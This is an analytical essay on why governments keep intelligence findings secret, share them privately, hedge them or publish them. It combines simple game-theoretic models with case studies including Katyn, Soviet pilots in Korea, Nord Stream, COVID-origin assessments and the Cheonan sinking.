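Suppose two opposition leaders could force the government to impose sanctions by demanding them together. Each would gain 1 from a joint demand but lose 3 by speaking up alone, so each will speak only if at least 75 per cent sure that the other will too. Both have read the secret finding at separate briefings, but each thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the other has read it, so neither speaks.

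Now an aide tells the first leader that the second has read the finding. The second still puts the chance that the first has read it at 60 per cent and will stay quiet. The first can work this out and stays quiet as well. If another aide then tells the second leader that the first has read it, each knows that the other has read it, but the first doesn't know that the second has been told. Both leaders still expect silence because each private message leaves one of them unsure what the other knows.

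Publishing the finding settles all of these doubts at once, and the leaders can then demand sanctions together. They may still not, because neither wants to speak alone and each may expect the other to hold back. But the government can no longer count on their doubts about each other or pretend that there is nothing to respond to.

### Audience costs

Political scientists have studied the related problem of how hard it is for a leader to retreat from a public confrontation. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which each leader decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs "audience costs", which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts.

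Suppose a leader would lose 2 units by conceding the dispute at the outset and 4.5 by fighting at any time, and each week of public confrontation adds 1 to the loss from backing down. After two weeks, the leader would lose 4 by backing down and would still rather do that than fight. After three weeks, the loss would be 5, and the leader would rather fight. An adversary who sees this should give way, unless the adversary would also rather fight than back down, in which case there is a war.

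In Fearon's model, publicly known military strength has no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both leaders have already taken it into account. The side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down. This helps a leader who wants to look determined. But a leader who has just learned that a powerful neighbour sank a ship, and does not want to fight over it, has a reason not to begin a confrontation by publicly accusing the neighbour.

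The evidence for audience costs outside surveys is thin. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for them in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats that committed them to act. They warned of unspecified "grave consequences", which left them a way out. Voters cared more about whether a policy was wise than whether it matched the leader's words, and the study found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Authoritarian governments that received threats didn't seem to reason about democratic audiences in the way the theory requires.

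In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues used a survey experiment to test whether people punish inconsistency itself. If they do, a president who joins a war after promising to stay out should lose support, just like one who abandons a threat. The experiment found a penalty in both cases. A replication in the summer of 2021, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), found a penalty only for abandoning a threat, which suggests that people may be punishing weakness more than broken promises.

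Snyder and Borghard also argue that voters care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. They cite Thomas Schelling's remark about the game of chicken, that anyone who turns down a public invitation to play has already played. A published finding of an attack works like such an invitation, so voters may punish a government that names a culprit and then does nothing, even if it never promised to respond.

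Leaders keep room to retreat, which is a better reason to doubt that publishing a finding forces them to respond. A government can name a culprit and say that it will respond at a time of its choosing, or blame rogue officers instead of the state that employed them. There is also a problem with the evidence. Snyder and Borghard mention the argument that sensible leaders avoid bluffs they would be punished for abandoning, so researchers seldom see the punishment. Similarly, if governments withhold the findings that would most constrain them, the published ones will make disclosure look safer than it is.

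### Accusations made in private

A government can confront the culprit privately. In earlier audience-cost models, a private threat was weak because the leader who made it could drop it without being punished at home. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) gave the threatened leader a domestic audience too, and showed that a private threat can then be as effective as a fully credible public one, even though it is less believable.

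Suppose a navy has proof that a rival's submarines are entering its waters, and its government demands that they stop. The rival would lose 2 by stopping, and 4 if it refused and faced sanctions. If the government accuses the rival publicly, the rival is certain that sanctions will follow a refusal. But giving way would then also humiliate it in front of its own people, raising its loss from 2 to 5, so it refuses. If the government accuses the rival privately, the rival thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance of sanctions. It would then lose 2.4 on average by refusing and 2 by giving way, so it withdraws its submarines.

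Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute over the boundary between Alaska and Canada. The argument gives a government an honourable reason to withhold a finding, since publicity might keep a dangerous practice going. But in a private meeting, the government could also ask for something in return for its silence, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive it had.

### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

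Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) is about why a government would help an enemy hide its secret operations. His best-known example is the air war over Korea. The Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly fighters and operate anti-aircraft guns, and these crews fought in all the big air battles between late 1950 and the spring of 1953. By the Soviet count, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft, according to John Schuessler's review in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020).

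American intelligence soon detected the Soviet pilots, as Lawfare says Moscow had good reason to expect. Washington kept the secret rather than tell the world that the Soviet Union was killing American airmen. The story came out in the early 1990s through former pilots and Soviet archives. Arbitter (2020), in *Book Review*, recounts that declassified American documents later showed that US officials had actively concealed it.

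Carson argues that both governments wanted to keep the war limited, an idea he had developed in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). Shulsky (2019), in *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, identifies two ways secrecy helped. It kept hawkish citizens on both sides from demanding victory regardless of the consequences, and it let each government show the other that it didn't want a bigger war. Moscow and Washington could do this without discussing it. Suppose Washington valued the propaganda from publicizing the pilots at 2 and the harm of a wider war at 20. Silence was then the better choice if publicity would have raised the chance of that war by more than 10 percentage points. Moscow could make the same calculation for itself.

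Older explanations of secrecy fit this behaviour less well. One is that governments hide operations from an enemy to gain a military advantage, but the Soviets already knew about their own pilots. Another is that democratic leaders hide wars from voters who oppose them, but Carson thinks the danger here came from voters who would have wanted more war. Washington may also have wanted to protect its means of detecting the pilots, so its silence alone doesn't show why it kept quiet. Carson draws on archives as well as behaviour, and his theory correctly accounts for both the outcome and the decision-making in 12 of the 16 interventions he examines.

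Schuessler identifies a weak point in the theory. It requires a wider war to be so terrible that every major power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that they will go to great lengths to prevent it. In the example above, two governments that both dreaded a wider war might have contained the conflict after the news broke, so the added risk might have been below 10 points. Schuessler suspects that modest stakes matter more, since the powers fought secretly in places where they could accept losing. Dan Reiter, in Goddard's roundtable, adds that secrecy limits how many troops a state can send. China intervened openly in Korea because a small secret force could not have driven the Americans back.

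Carson also describes governments that keep refusing to acknowledge an intervention after it has been exposed. Reiter finds this puzzling and asks why the pretense matters when everyone can see through it. Part of the answer may be that exposure doesn't quite make an operation common knowledge in the sense that matters to politicians. After a newspaper reports it, a minister can still say "we can't confirm that", and a rival who wants to avoid a fight can accept the answer.

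### A second audience

The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that adding a second audience can change whether the first believes what it hears. They studied cheap talk, so the following example assumes that nobody can check what the government says.

Suppose a government knows whether a partner or a rival carried out an attack. The injured country's investigators will provide help worth 2 to the government if they learn the truth and worth nothing if they don't. The government also gains 3 if its own voters blame the rival, whoever was responsible. If it talks to the investigators alone, it has no reason to lie, so they can believe it. But suppose it has to speak in public and the partner did it. If people believed its statements, it would gain 2 by telling the truth and 3 by blaming the rival, so it would lie. The investigators know this and disregard the statement,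 whichever country the government blames. Because the voters are also listening, the government can't credibly tell the investigators the truth, even though they would have helped it in return.

If the voters' good opinion were worth only 1 to the government, it would tell the truth in public. The voters would believe it because the investigators were also listening, though it could never have convinced them of the same thing in private.

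Sometimes only a public statement is credible. Suppose a government wants its voters to think a ship was attacked and its trading partners to think it had an accident. Neither group would trust a private briefing. But say that convincing voters of an attack is worth 3 to the government after a real attack and 1 after an accident, while convincing partners of an accident is worth 1 after a real attack and 3 after an accident. A true public statement then brings the government 3 and a false one brings 1, so everyone can believe what it says publicly. If these values were reversed, the government would lie in both cases and nobody would learn anything.

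A private briefing can therefore convey information that a government could not release at a press conference. People outside the room, however, cannot tell whether the government chose a briefing for that reason.

### Katyn

In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers. On 13 April 1943 Germany announced that its forces had found mass graves in the Katyn forest near Smolensk and blamed the Soviets, who blamed the Germans. The Polish government in exile in London publicly asked the Red Cross to investigate. Although it had not accused Stalin, he broke off relations with it before the end of the month.

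Britain depended on the Soviet army, which was doing most of the fighting against Germany. On 4 May the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that the government had no wish to blame anyone except the common enemy. Later that month Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, sent Eden a long report concluding that the Soviets were probably guilty. He pointed out that the prisoners' letters home had stopped in the spring of 1940, and that Moscow had never satisfactorily explained to the Poles where the men were. In August Churchill sent Roosevelt a copy and asked for it back, explaining that Britain was not circulating it officially.

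In May 1943 the Germans took John Van Vliet, a captured American lieutenant colonel, to see the graves at Katyn. He distrusted his captors, but he noticed that the dead men's boots and uniforms showed too little wear for them to have lived in Soviet camps until the Germans arrived in 1941. Van Vliet reported this to Army intelligence in Washington in May 1945. Its chief, General Clayton Bissell, classified the report top secret, and the Army later couldn't find it. In March 1945 Roosevelt had also forbidden George Earle, a former envoy who held the Soviets responsible for the killings, to publish anything he had learned in office about an ally.

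Some of this reticence may have come from honest doubt. The Nazis had handled much of the evidence, and they had a motive to divide their enemies and were carrying out massacres themselves. O'Malley's case was circumstantial. In January 1944 Kathleen Harriman, the American ambassador's daughter, visited the graves with a Soviet commission and accepted its account. A cautious official could have concluded from all this that the question was open.

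Doubt doesn't explain how officials handled the evidence. A government that is unsure can say so, and has no need to classify an eyewitness report or silence a former envoy. Bissell told a congressional committee in 1952 that he had acted in the spirit of the Yalta agreement, at a time when Washington wanted Soviet help against Japan. He had reason to defend himself, but protecting an alliance with Stalin was an unflattering excuse to offer during the Korean War.

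If the alliance was the reason for silence, the silence should have ended with it. In the United States it roughly did. By 1951 the Soviet Union was an adversary, and the House of Representatives had set up the committee that heard Bissell and later concluded publicly that the Soviets were guilty. British governments kept avoiding the question into the 1970s, long after the alliance had ended. They may have feared a quarrel with Moscow, or the embarrassment of explaining what O'Malley had told them in 1943. The Soviet Union admitted responsibility in April 1990.

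### Nord Stream

Any finding about the Nord Stream explosions was going to be inconvenient for Western governments, whether it pointed to Russia or Ukraine. By the end of February 2024, Sweden and Denmark had both closed their inquiries without naming anyone.

Sweden and Denmark gave different legal reasons for closing their Nord Stream investigations. The Swedish Prosecution Authority cited a lack of jurisdiction, after investigators had examined the site, analysed ship movements and found nothing to suggest that Swedish citizens had taken part. The Danish police said there were insufficient grounds for a criminal case and declined to comment further, according to JURIST's *Denmark police conclude investigation into Nord Stream rupture*. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the Danish decision bordered on the absurd.

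The Swedish explanation is fairly credible, since Sweden also handed its evidence to German prosecutors. The Danish explanation is harder to assess because the police didn't say what was missing. They may have lacked a suspect or evidence strong enough for a court, or been content to leave the matter to Germany. Danish ministers would have had a reason to welcome that outcome because of the alliance with Ukraine, but this doesn't show that they caused it.

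By then many people already had a suspect in mind. In November 2023 The Washington Post had reported that a Ukrainian colonel, Roman Chervinsky, coordinated the attack, which his lawyer denied. Germany kept supporting Ukraine. Its ministers could treat the report as an allegation, and other governments had no reason to press them on it. A court judgment would be much harder to dismiss. Clemens Fischer, an international law expert quoted by Meduza, thinks a ruling against the Ukrainian state would make it "very difficult" for Berlin to continue its support without conditions.

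German prosecutors have nevertheless pursued the case. They issued seven arrest warrants and had Serhiy Kuznetsov extradited from Italy in November 2025. His trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026. The charges include causing an explosion and being an accomplice to war crimes by attacking civilian infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). Prosecutors justify the war-crimes charge partly by arguing that Kuznetsov was a serving soldier who acted with the Ukrainian authorities' knowledge. Whether those authorities knew is the most awkward question for Berlin, and prosecutors have made it part of their case, which is further evidence that ministers are not directing them.

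Politics was more visible in Poland, where the police arrested another suspect, Volodymyr Zhuravlev, in 2025. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said publicly that handing him over was not in Poland's interest. A Warsaw court then refused to extradite him, citing a lack of evidence. The judges may have reached that view independently of Tusk, but legal and political reasons both favored refusal, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered. Croatia arrested Zhuravlev in August 2026, and he has applied for asylum there to avoid extradition to Germany.

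Kuznetsov's lawyers say he was in Ukraine at the time and had nothing to do with the attack. They have also argued that blowing up Russian infrastructure may not have been a crime, according to Cyprus Mail's *Lawyers at start of Nord Stream trial* (2026). President Zelenskyy denies that Ukraine was involved. The court rejected a Russian application to join the case, according to the German press report *Sabotage an Nord Stream*, so Moscow can't use the hearings to press its claim that American and British intelligence helped stage the explosions.

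The defence then tried to end the trial by arguing that Kuznetsov was still a soldier, that Ukrainian law forbade him to speak for reasons of national security, and that German law doesn't allow a court to convict someone who can't speak in his own defence. The court rejected this argument on 27 October, ruling that a foreign country's conditions of service don't limit anyone's freedom to testify in Germany (ABC News' *German court rejects bid to end Ukrainian ex-officer's trial over Nord Stream* (2026)). If the court had accepted it, a government could have protected its agents abroad from prosecution by swearing them to silence.

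On 17 November witnesses traced the route of the *Andromeda*, the sailing yacht that prosecutors believe carried the bombers, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Nordstream-Prozess* (2026). The court has scheduled hearings into early 2027, and a verdict could take years. Until then the German government has a sound legal reason not to comment, since the case belongs to independent judges, but silence is also very convenient for it. Observers will be able to distinguish these motives only if the court finds that Ukrainian state bodies ordered the attack, because ministers will then have to choose a response without a pending trial to point to.

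## Holding back to avoid being proved wrong

The governments in the earlier models know that their findings are true. Real inquiries usually reach only a probable conclusion, so a government that publishes its finding may later turn out to have accused the wrong party. Reputational hedging means keeping a finding unpublished so that no later evidence can contradict it. This protects a government's reputation for accuracy, which is different from its reputation for honesty because a government can be wrong in good faith.

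### How sure a government has to be

Let *q* be the government's confidence that its finding is right. Publishing brings a benefit, *B*, such as credit for candour or support for a new policy. Silence has a cost, *s*, such as public suspicion. The truth will later emerge with probability *r*, and if it contradicts a published finding, the government loses *L*. The chance of that happening is *r*(1 − *q*), so the government publishes when

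*B* + *s* > *r*(1 − *q*)*L*

To publish, the government therefore needs confidence higher than 1 − (*B* + *s*)/(*rL*). Suppose that *B* and *s* add up to 1, that the truth has an even chance of emerging, and that being proved wrong would mean a loss of 12. The government then needs to be more than 83 per cent sure. If it is only 75 per cent sure, publishing brings an expected loss of 1.5 and a gain of only 1, so it withholds the finding, even though the finding is three times as likely to be right as wrong.

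| Quantity | Confidence needed if it halves | Confidence needed if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the truth emerges (*r*) | 67% | 92% |
| Loss if proved wrong (*L*) | 67% | 92% |
| Benefit of publishing plus cost of silence (*B* + *s*) | 92% | 67% |

If the truth has less than one chance in twelve of emerging, the government publishes its finding however unsure it is. Fear of being proved wrong is therefore a poor explanation for silence about an event when nobody expects the truth to emerge. For the officials who decide, *r* is the chance that the truth emerges while they can still be blamed, so a minister about to retire risks less by publishing than one who has just taken office.

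The model leaves out any reward for being proved right. If that reward were worth 2, the required confidence would fall from 83 to 71 per cent. But officials usually get less credit for a correct accusation than blame for a false one.

If governments' confidence is spread evenly between 50 and 100 per cent, the two-thirds that stay silent in the original example are 67 per cent sure on average. A sceptical reading of their silence is wrong here, because they are silent out of doubt and the public can't tell which cause they favour. The public also loses useful information, since a finding with a two-in-three chance of being right may be good enough for a navy deciding whether to sweep for mines.

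### Experts who want to look accurate

Being proved wrong can hurt a government because the error suggests that its investigators are less capable than they seemed. In *Reputational Cheap Talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who wants to seem well informed and whose audience compares the expert's report with what turns out to be true. They show that the expert usually has a reason to distort the report somewhat, and that in equilibrium the audience learns only part of what the expert knows.

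Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 per cent chance that a ship was attacked and a 90 per cent chance that it had an accident. Half of all intelligence agencies are competent and always identify the cause, while the rest are guessing without realising it. An agency whose evidence points to an attack may be one of the guessers, so it should put the probability of an attack at only 25 per cent.

Outsiders who take reports at face value will put an agency's chance of being competent at two-thirds if its report proves right and at zero if it proves wrong. When the truth is sure to emerge, an agency whose evidence points to an attack can expect a rating of 17 per cent on average if it reports an attack and 50 per cent if it reports an accident. It will therefore report an accident. Outsiders who understand this learn nothing from the report, because every agency would report an accident.

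Honest reporting becomes possible if outsiders initially put the chance of an attack at 25 per cent or more, because the agency's evidence then makes an attack at least as likely as an accident. But if nobody knows that the agency has investigated, it can also stay silent and keep its initial 50 per cent rating. In that case, it will report an attack only if it is at least 75 per cent sure. This threshold doesn't depend on *r*, because the agency is rewarded for being right or penalised for being wrong only if the truth comes out.

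An agency also has to consider what others have already said. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein explain why a manager may copy an earlier manager's investment despite having evidence against it. A manager who fails alone looks incompetent, but when several fail together, people can blame bad luck, because good managers tend to see the same evidence.

The effect can be large. Suppose now that competent agencies all read the evidence the same way but are right only 80 per cent of the time, and that the two possible causes, a mine and a torpedo, are equally likely. One agency has announced that a mine sank the ship, while a second has evidence of a torpedo. Outsiders expect both to report what they believe. If the second agency turns out to be wrong, outsiders put its chance of being competent at 46 per cent if it agreed with the first and 13 per cent if it disagreed.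 If it turns out to be right, they put that chance at 65 per cent if it agreed and 53 per cent if it disagreed.

The second agency can't tell which of them is right, so it does better by agreeing, which gives it an average rating of 56 per cent, against 33 per cent for disagreeing. Officials who refuse to sign a report they don't believe can still keep quiet, which leaves the agency's rating at 50 per cent if nobody knows it has investigated. Contrary findings are therefore the most likely to go unpublished, and the published findings will make agencies seem to agree more than they do.

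### Publishing a finding with its doubts

A government can also publish its finding and say how unsure it is. American intelligence agencies use two scales for this. One measures likelihood, and their common standard defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95. The other measures confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence. Analysts can consider something likely and still have low confidence because their sources are few or contradictory.

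A qualified statement gives the government less credit if it is right and less blame if it is wrong. Suppose that in the original example *B* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.4, and that qualifying the statement halves the benefit to 0.3 but cuts the loss from 12 to 3. The government now stays silent only if it is less than 53 per cent sure. Between 53 and 93 per cent it publishes the qualified statement, and above that it states the finding without qualification. It therefore publishes most of the findings it would otherwise have withheld.

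In January 2025, the CIA published a hedged assessment of the origin of COVID-19. Klepper (2025), in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, reports that the agency judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence, and said both remained plausible. The agency based its assessment on a new analysis of existing intelligence.

Readers can ignore the qualification. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the assessment and said that the most important thing now was "to make China pay". The Chinese embassy dismissed it as having no credibility. If audiences treat a qualified statement as a flat accusation, a government whose statement proves wrong will take most of the blame it would have taken for a flat accusation. In the example, if the loss falls only from 12 to 9, the government has to be 84 per cent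 sure before it will publish the qualified version, so the qualification no longer helps.

The timing of the CIA's release also shows the effect of *B*. The agency's analysts completed the assessment at the request of the Biden administration and the previous director, William Burns. John Ratcliffe, the new director, ordered its release two days after he was sworn in. He had said in 2023 that a laboratory leak was the only theory supported by science, intelligence and common sense. He therefore had more to gain by publishing than Burns did, although the agency's confidence in the assessment hadn't changed.

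### Germany's assessment of the origin of COVID-19

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, reached a similar conclusion in 2020, apparently with much greater confidence, and the government kept it secret. The newspapers Süddeutsche Zeitung and Die Zeit revealed it on 12 March 2025. They reported that the BND had put the likelihood of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95 per cent, according to *COVID pandemic likely unleashed by lab mishap* (Jones, 2025). The Reuters account in Global News' *COVID-19 likely leaked from Wuhan lab, reports say Germany’s spies assessed* gives 80 to 90 per cent.

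The BND drew on public data and on material it obtained in an operation called Saaremaa, some of it from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The newspapers said this material pointed to risky experiments that modified viruses and to breaches of laboratory safety rules. It included unpublished doctoral theses from Wuhan, according to *Merkel denies covering up report on COVID-19 origins*, an AFP report in Gulf News. China's foreign ministry denies that the institute carried out such experiments on coronaviruses or leaked the virus.

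The BND's estimate of 80 to 95 per cent may suggest more precision than the agency had. American analysts call exactly that range "very likely", so the figure may have been converted from a verbal rating. BBC's *German spy agency 'believed Covid likely started in lab'* says that the BND rated the theory "likely" and had no definitive proof. The percentages also don't show how good the analysts thought their evidence was.

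Few people saw the assessment. Angela Merkel's chancellery commissioned it and decided not to publish it, according to DocCheck, a medical news site. BND head Bruno Kahl reportedly told her successor, Olaf Scholz, about it soon after the change of government in 2021. The parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services wasn't told. Jens Spahn, the health minister during the first two years of the pandemic, said he learned of the finding from the media. The BND shared it with the CIA in the autumn of 2024, and late that year the government asked outside scientists to review it.

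The reported reasons for secrecy were fear of causing panic and of a diplomatic crisis with Beijing. Only RT's *German spies hid evidence of Covid origin for years* says the newspapers also reported fear of a possible mistake. RT is a Russian state outlet with an interest in embarrassing Berlin, so its summary is weak evidence of what German officials thought. Merkel's office said she rejected the accusation of a cover-up "very clearly", and referred questions about the details to the chancellery, which holds the files.

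Germany's caution would have made sense in 2020 even without a quarrel with China. Many scientists considered a natural origin more likely, so the BND would have been contradicting the experts. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect an agency in that position to hold back. The BND had also been embarrassed before. An Iraqi informant it had questioned, code-named Curveball, was the main source for the false story of mobile biological weapons laboratories that the United States presented to the UN in 2003.

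The numbers support hedging only under some assumptions. With the original figures, a government stays silent if it is 80 per cent sure but publishes if it is 95 per cent sure. Wrongly blaming China for millions of deaths would presumably be worse than an ordinary error, which would raise *L*. If *L* doubles to 24, the government needs to be 92 per cent sure before publishing, and most of the reported range falls below that threshold.

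But hedging only makes sense if there is a reasonable chance that the truth will emerge. Klepper reports that intelligence officials think the question may never be resolved, because China won't cooperate. German officials might have been more hopeful of an answer in 2020, since researchers had found infected civets at a market within months of recognising SARS in 2003. As the years passed without an answer, the risk of being proved wrong fell, so hedging became a weaker reason for silence. A government can still suffer for contradicting most virologists, even if nobody ever proves it wrong.

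The review by outside scientists fits hedging better, because a government that wants to publish but fears a mistake should try to raise its confidence first. The scientists included Lars Schaade, head of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, and the Berlin virologist Christian Drosten. Drosten said the BND's summary impressed him, but he couldn't judge it scientifically because the group hadn't received the underlying data (see blue News' *Investigation into the origins of the coronavirus pandemic should be shared* (2025)). He still thought the public evidence favoured a natural origin. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung reported that some of the scientists were more convinced than others, according to Vienna.at's *German Federal Intelligence Service Believes in Laboratory Accident in China*. A review without the data could do little to reassure a nervous minister, though it would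 protect the BND's sources.

The oversight panel said on 13 March 2025 that the government should inform the public no later than the end of the review. It also noted that the government's account of events differed in some respects from the newspapers' accounts.

A newspaper publisher had meanwhile gone to court to find out when the BND had told the chancellery about its findings, whether anyone had classified them, and whether a certain virologist had security clearance. Schmitz-Berndt (2025), in *Federal Administrative Court*, explains that the court rejected the request on 14 April 2025, although it accepted that the public interest was high. The judges thought answers could expose the BND's sources and damage its cooperation with foreign services. They also accepted the BND's argument that disclosure could have serious economic and political consequences for relations with China. The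 same court had protected Germany's foreign interests in 2024, when it ruled on a press request for the BND's assessment of the military situation in Ukraine.

These reasons would apply even to a finding that was certainly true. If publishing would damage relations with China badly enough, *B* becomes negative. Suppose it falls to −1 while the penalty for silence stays at 0.4. Publishing would then leave the government 0.6 worse off than silence, so it stays silent even at 100 per cent confidence. One way to separate hedging from the other motives is therefore to ask whether the government would have published if it had been certain. Germany's arguments in court suggest that it wouldn't have, though lawyers defending a refusal naturally choose grounds that courts accept, which don't include a fear of being wrong.

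A new government under Friedrich Merz took office in May 2025 and kept the assessment secret. On 1 July it replied to questions from the far-right AfD party (Deutscher Bundestag, *Laborursprung des SARS-CoV-2-Virus*, 2025). It refused to say why its predecessors had chosen secrecy, whether anyone in government had doubted the BND's reasoning, or what the outside scientists had found. It said it had to protect sources and partner services, and that even depositing the information confidentially in parliament would be too risky. It added that its refusal neither confirmed nor denied what the questions assumed.

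In the same reply, the government says it can't reach a conclusive view on the origin of the virus because its evaluation isn't finished. No later discovery could contradict that position, so it protects the government from being proved wrong, whatever the motive. The position could also be sincere, because an intelligence service can think an accident probable while ministers, who also listen to virologists, remain undecided.

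The United States has released more, but its releases haven't settled the question either. A law passed in December 2025 gave the intelligence agencies 180 days to review and publish more of what they held. On 18 June 2026, two days after the deadline, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released 67 documents. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists mostly emails, along with published papers on both sides of the argument and a May 2020 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. That report argued that the Wuhan institute had the capabilities and research activities a laboratory origin would require, but this doesn't show that one occurred, as U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* explains.

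The announcement was much less cautious than the documents. ODNI titled it *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, presenting as fact both that the virus came from a laboratory and that Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious disease institute, was responsible. The CIA had expressed low confidence in a laboratory origin 17 months earlier. ODNI's director, Tulsi Gabbard, was about to leave office, and the hedging model predicts bolder claims from departing officials because they will be gone if the truth emerges. But Gabbard had also presented the release as part of President Trump's campaign for transparency, which gave her a political reason for bold wording, so the model isn't needed to explain it.

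ODNI released other records that month in response to a lawsuit, but substantial passages were still blacked out, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. In November a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed the agency's claim that it could release no more, saying that the reports remained readable after redaction (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*). If so, the agencies could publish more of their reasoning without exposing their sources, and outsiders could start to judge how much confidence it deserves.

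### Russia's review of the Cheonan sinking

Russia had less at stake than Germany when it examined the sinking of the Cheonan, and it could have published its doubts without accusing anyone. The Cheonan was a South Korean corvette that broke in two on 26 March 2010 near Baengnyeong Island, close to the disputed sea border with North Korea. Forty-six of its 104 crew died.

South Korea investigated with experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and announced on 20 May that a North Korean torpedo had exploded under the ship without touching it. The investigators said the shock wave and gas bubble had split the hull. Five days earlier, a fishing boat searching the area had brought up a torpedo's propellers and motor, with "No. 1" written on one part in Korean. North Korea denied any involvement.

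Russian naval specialists arrived at the end of May and spent about a week examining the evidence. The Russian government never officially published their findings. In June, an unnamed naval source told the Russian news agency Interfax that some of the evidence against North Korea wasn't weighty enough. This remark cast doubt on South Korea's conclusion without offering another that could prove wrong, and the government could disown an anonymous source.

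On 27 July Hankyoreh, a Seoul newspaper critical of the South Korean government, published what it described as a summary of the Russian review. According to the document, the reviewers agreed that an explosion outside the hull had sunk the ship. But they suggested that the Cheonan had touched the bottom in shallow water, caught a fishing net in its right propeller and then set off a mine while heading for deeper water. They also questioned the official time of the explosion and said that the recovered torpedo parts looked as if they had been in the water for six months or more.

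South Korea replied that Russia had not officially sent it any results, and stood by its own conclusion. It published its full report in September. Russia never confirmed the document attributed to its specialists, so readers couldn't know whether it was the final version or an early draft, or how confident the specialists were. Russia also avoided having to defend a theory that South Korea was in a good position to test, since it held the wreck.

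Donald Gregg, a former CIA officer and American ambassador to South Korea, offered another explanation in *Testing North Korean Waters*, a New York Times article (Gregg, 2010). He wrote that he had asked a well-placed Russian friend why the report was still secret. The friend answered that releasing it would do great political damage to the South Korean president, Lee Myung-bak, and embarrass President Obama. Washington and Moscow were then trying to improve relations, and had signed a treaty limiting nuclear weapons in April.

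Gregg's account is second-hand and depends on one unnamed person, whose explanation flatters Moscow by implying that its evidence was strong enough to discredit Seoul's. However, fear of being wrong doesn't alone explain why Russia didn't officially publish even a qualified statement, for example that its specialists thought a mine more likely but had seen too little to be sure. Consideration for Lee and Obama, as in Gregg's account, would explain it, since a qualified Russian finding would have embarrassed them almost as much as a confident one.

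The evidence may simply have been inconclusive. A small team had spent a week with material that another government had collected, and its superiors may never have adopted a conclusion. Russia's conduct at the United Nations is consistent with this. On 9 July the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, condemned "the attack" that sank the Cheonan. The Council didn't say who was responsible, and it noted both South Korea's findings and North Korea's denial. A government convinced that the ship had drifted onto a mine would have had reason to object to the word "attack", though it might have accepted the word to get a compromise.

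Later events make Gregg's explanation less plausible as a reason for Russia's continued silence. Lee left office in 2013 and Obama in 2017. In 2024 Russia signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea, which would welcome an official Russian finding that a mine sank the ship. By then Moscow's relations with Seoul and Washington were so poor that releasing the report would have done them little further harm. If Moscow had been keeping the report as a bargaining chip, it would have had good reason to use it by now. Russian officials may have stayed silent because they never trusted the finding enough to defend it, though they may equally have lost interest in a sixteen-year-old report.

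## Using unpublished evidence as leverage

A government can use an unpublished finding as leverage if the state or group that the finding would harm (the target) would make concessions to keep it secret. The Russian review of the Cheonan sinking might have been such a finding. Once a government publishes a finding, it loses this leverage, because the target no longer has a secret to protect.

### The price of silence

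Let *D* be the target's loss if the government publishes, and *g* the government's own gain from publishing, such as sympathy abroad or support for sanctions. Suppose *D* is 10 and *g* is 2. The target will give up to 10 in exchange for silence, and the government will accept anything above 2. The target might offer a policy concession, such as closing a laboratory or withdrawing troops. If the two sides split the difference, the government gets 6 instead of 2, and the target loses 6 instead of 10. If silence also made the public suspicious, and this harmed the government by 1, the government's minimum would rise from 2 to 3. If *g* were 12, no concession would suit both sides and the government would publish.

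The threat is credible when *g* is positive, because the government does better by publishing if the target refuses. But publishing might expose a valuable source and make *g* negative, say −2. The target can then refuse, knowing that the government would hurt itself by carrying out the threat.

A government in that position needs another way to make its threat credible. Concern for its reputation may do this. A government that expects to demand 6 from another target later should accept a loss of 2 now if this raises the chance of that later payment by more than a third. It can also commit itself in advance, for example by giving a copy of the evidence to an ally that will publish it unless the target complies.

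### Why the target may refuse

The government can't prove that it will stay silent once the target has given it what it wants, because it can hand over a document and keep a copy. After receiving 6, it could still gain 2 by publishing, and a target that expects this will give nothing. That gain makes the threat to publish credible, but it also makes the promise of silence hard to believe. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls the general problem an "assurance dilemma". Strong states succeed at coercion only a third of the time, and Pauly argues that it often fails because targets expect punishment even if they comply.

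Spreading the target's concessions over time gives the government a reason to keep withholding its evidence. Suppose the target makes concessions worth 0.6 a year, and both sides value a concession next year at 90 per cent of one today. An endless series starting today is then worth 6. Just after any concession, the remaining ones are worth 5.4, so the government would lose by giving them up for the 2 it would gain from publishing. A continuing concession, such as leaving a reactor shut, therefore works better than a single one. But a new government that would gain 8 by publishing will demand more or publish.

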